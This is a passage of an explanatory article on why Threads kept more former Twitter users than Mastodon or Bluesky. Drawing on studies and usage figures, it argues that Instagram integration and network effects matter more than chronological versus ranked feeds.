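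Jeong and colleagues found no sign that Threads kept its first users from Twitter better than Bluesky did, as it should have if chronological feeds were the main reason newcomers drift away. The number active on Threads rose for about a week and then began to fall, before the Following feed existed. The number active only on Bluesky began to fall a few days later, and activity among people who moved to Mastodon hardly changed.

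This comparison includes only 679 people on Threads, perhaps because Twitter was hiding tweets that linked there. It may also miss people who disliked Mastodon and left, since many of the Mastodon users had moved months earlier. Even so, the early fall on Threads shows that ranking didn't sustain the initial rush of curious newcomers.

Over a longer period Threads grew while the other two shrank. The table gives active users or posters, not registrations.

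| Platform | Main feed | Earlier activity | Later activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mastodon | Followed accounts, newest first | 2.5 million monthly users, December 2022 | 908,000 monthly users, January 2025 |
| Bluesky | Followed accounts, newest first, with other feeds to choose from | 1.5 million daily posters after the 2024 US election | About 1 million daily posters |
| Threads | Ranked, with recommendations | Just under 100 million monthly users, October 2023 | More than 400 million monthly users, August 2025 |

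The Bluesky figures come from Social Media Today, which said the number of posters was still falling steadily. The rows aren't directly comparable because many people read without posting. Within each row, though, Mastodon was down nearly two-thirds from its peak, Bluesky was down a third, and Threads had quadrupled.

Bluesky had more than 25.9 million registered accounts in December 2024, according to *Who Belongs Together?* (2026), and over 44 million in May 2026, according to Knight Lab, but Knight Lab also describes a "lack of sustained usage".

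### Does a feed without ranking fail to keep people?

The figures fit the idea that chronological feeds make newcomers more likely to leave, and so do the trials in which people used platforms less without ranking. But most newcomers didn't join for a chronological feed. Only 10.7% of the scientists mentioned any of Bluesky's features as a reason for trying it, and control over the feed was one of several such features.

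The feed also can't explain when Bluesky gained and lost activity, because the default feed was chronological throughout. According to Quelle and Bovet, activity rose until September 2023, declined, reached a record when the platform opened to everyone in February 2024, and fell again within months. Events brought people in and many soon stopped using it, as happened on Threads, which had a ranked feed. The type of feed could still affect how many people stayed after each wave, but nobody has measured that separately.

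Instagram better explains much of Threads' advantage. People join Threads with an Instagram account, so newcomers can start with contacts as well as recommendations. Meta can also show Threads posts inside Instagram, to people who might never have looked for an alternative to Twitter.

In *Reputation Transfer in the Twitter Diaspora* (2024), Radivojevic, Adams and colleagues took X usernames from older datasets and searched for identical names on other platforms. They found 7,740 on Threads, 1,019 on Mastodon and 380 on Truth Social, Donald Trump's platform. People with more followers on X also tended to have more on Threads (a correlation of 0.70), but there was no significant relationship on Mastodon or Truth Social.

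Matching usernames don't prove that two accounts belong to the same person, or that anyone moved from X. Threads usernames usually come from Instagram, so many of these people may have joined from there without thinking about X. The correlation doesn't show that X followers moved either. A singer with a large audience on X probably has one on Instagram too, and some of those Instagram followers could easily follow the singer to Threads. The result is therefore more useful as evidence about Instagram than about migration from X.

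People who depend on an audience had the most reason to care whether others would move too. The share of news influencers in a Pew Research Center sample who had a Bluesky account rose from 21% before the 2024 election to 43% by March 2025, but most of them were also on X and still posted there frequently. Some of the journalists whom Ng and Ray interviewed also missed Twitter's search, private messages and tools for organising contacts. One thought committing to Mastodon was a gamble, because a person could spend years building an audience there and then see the platform fade. A better feed might have made Mastodon more pleasant to use in the meantime, but it couldn't have removed the uncertainty about whether others would join.
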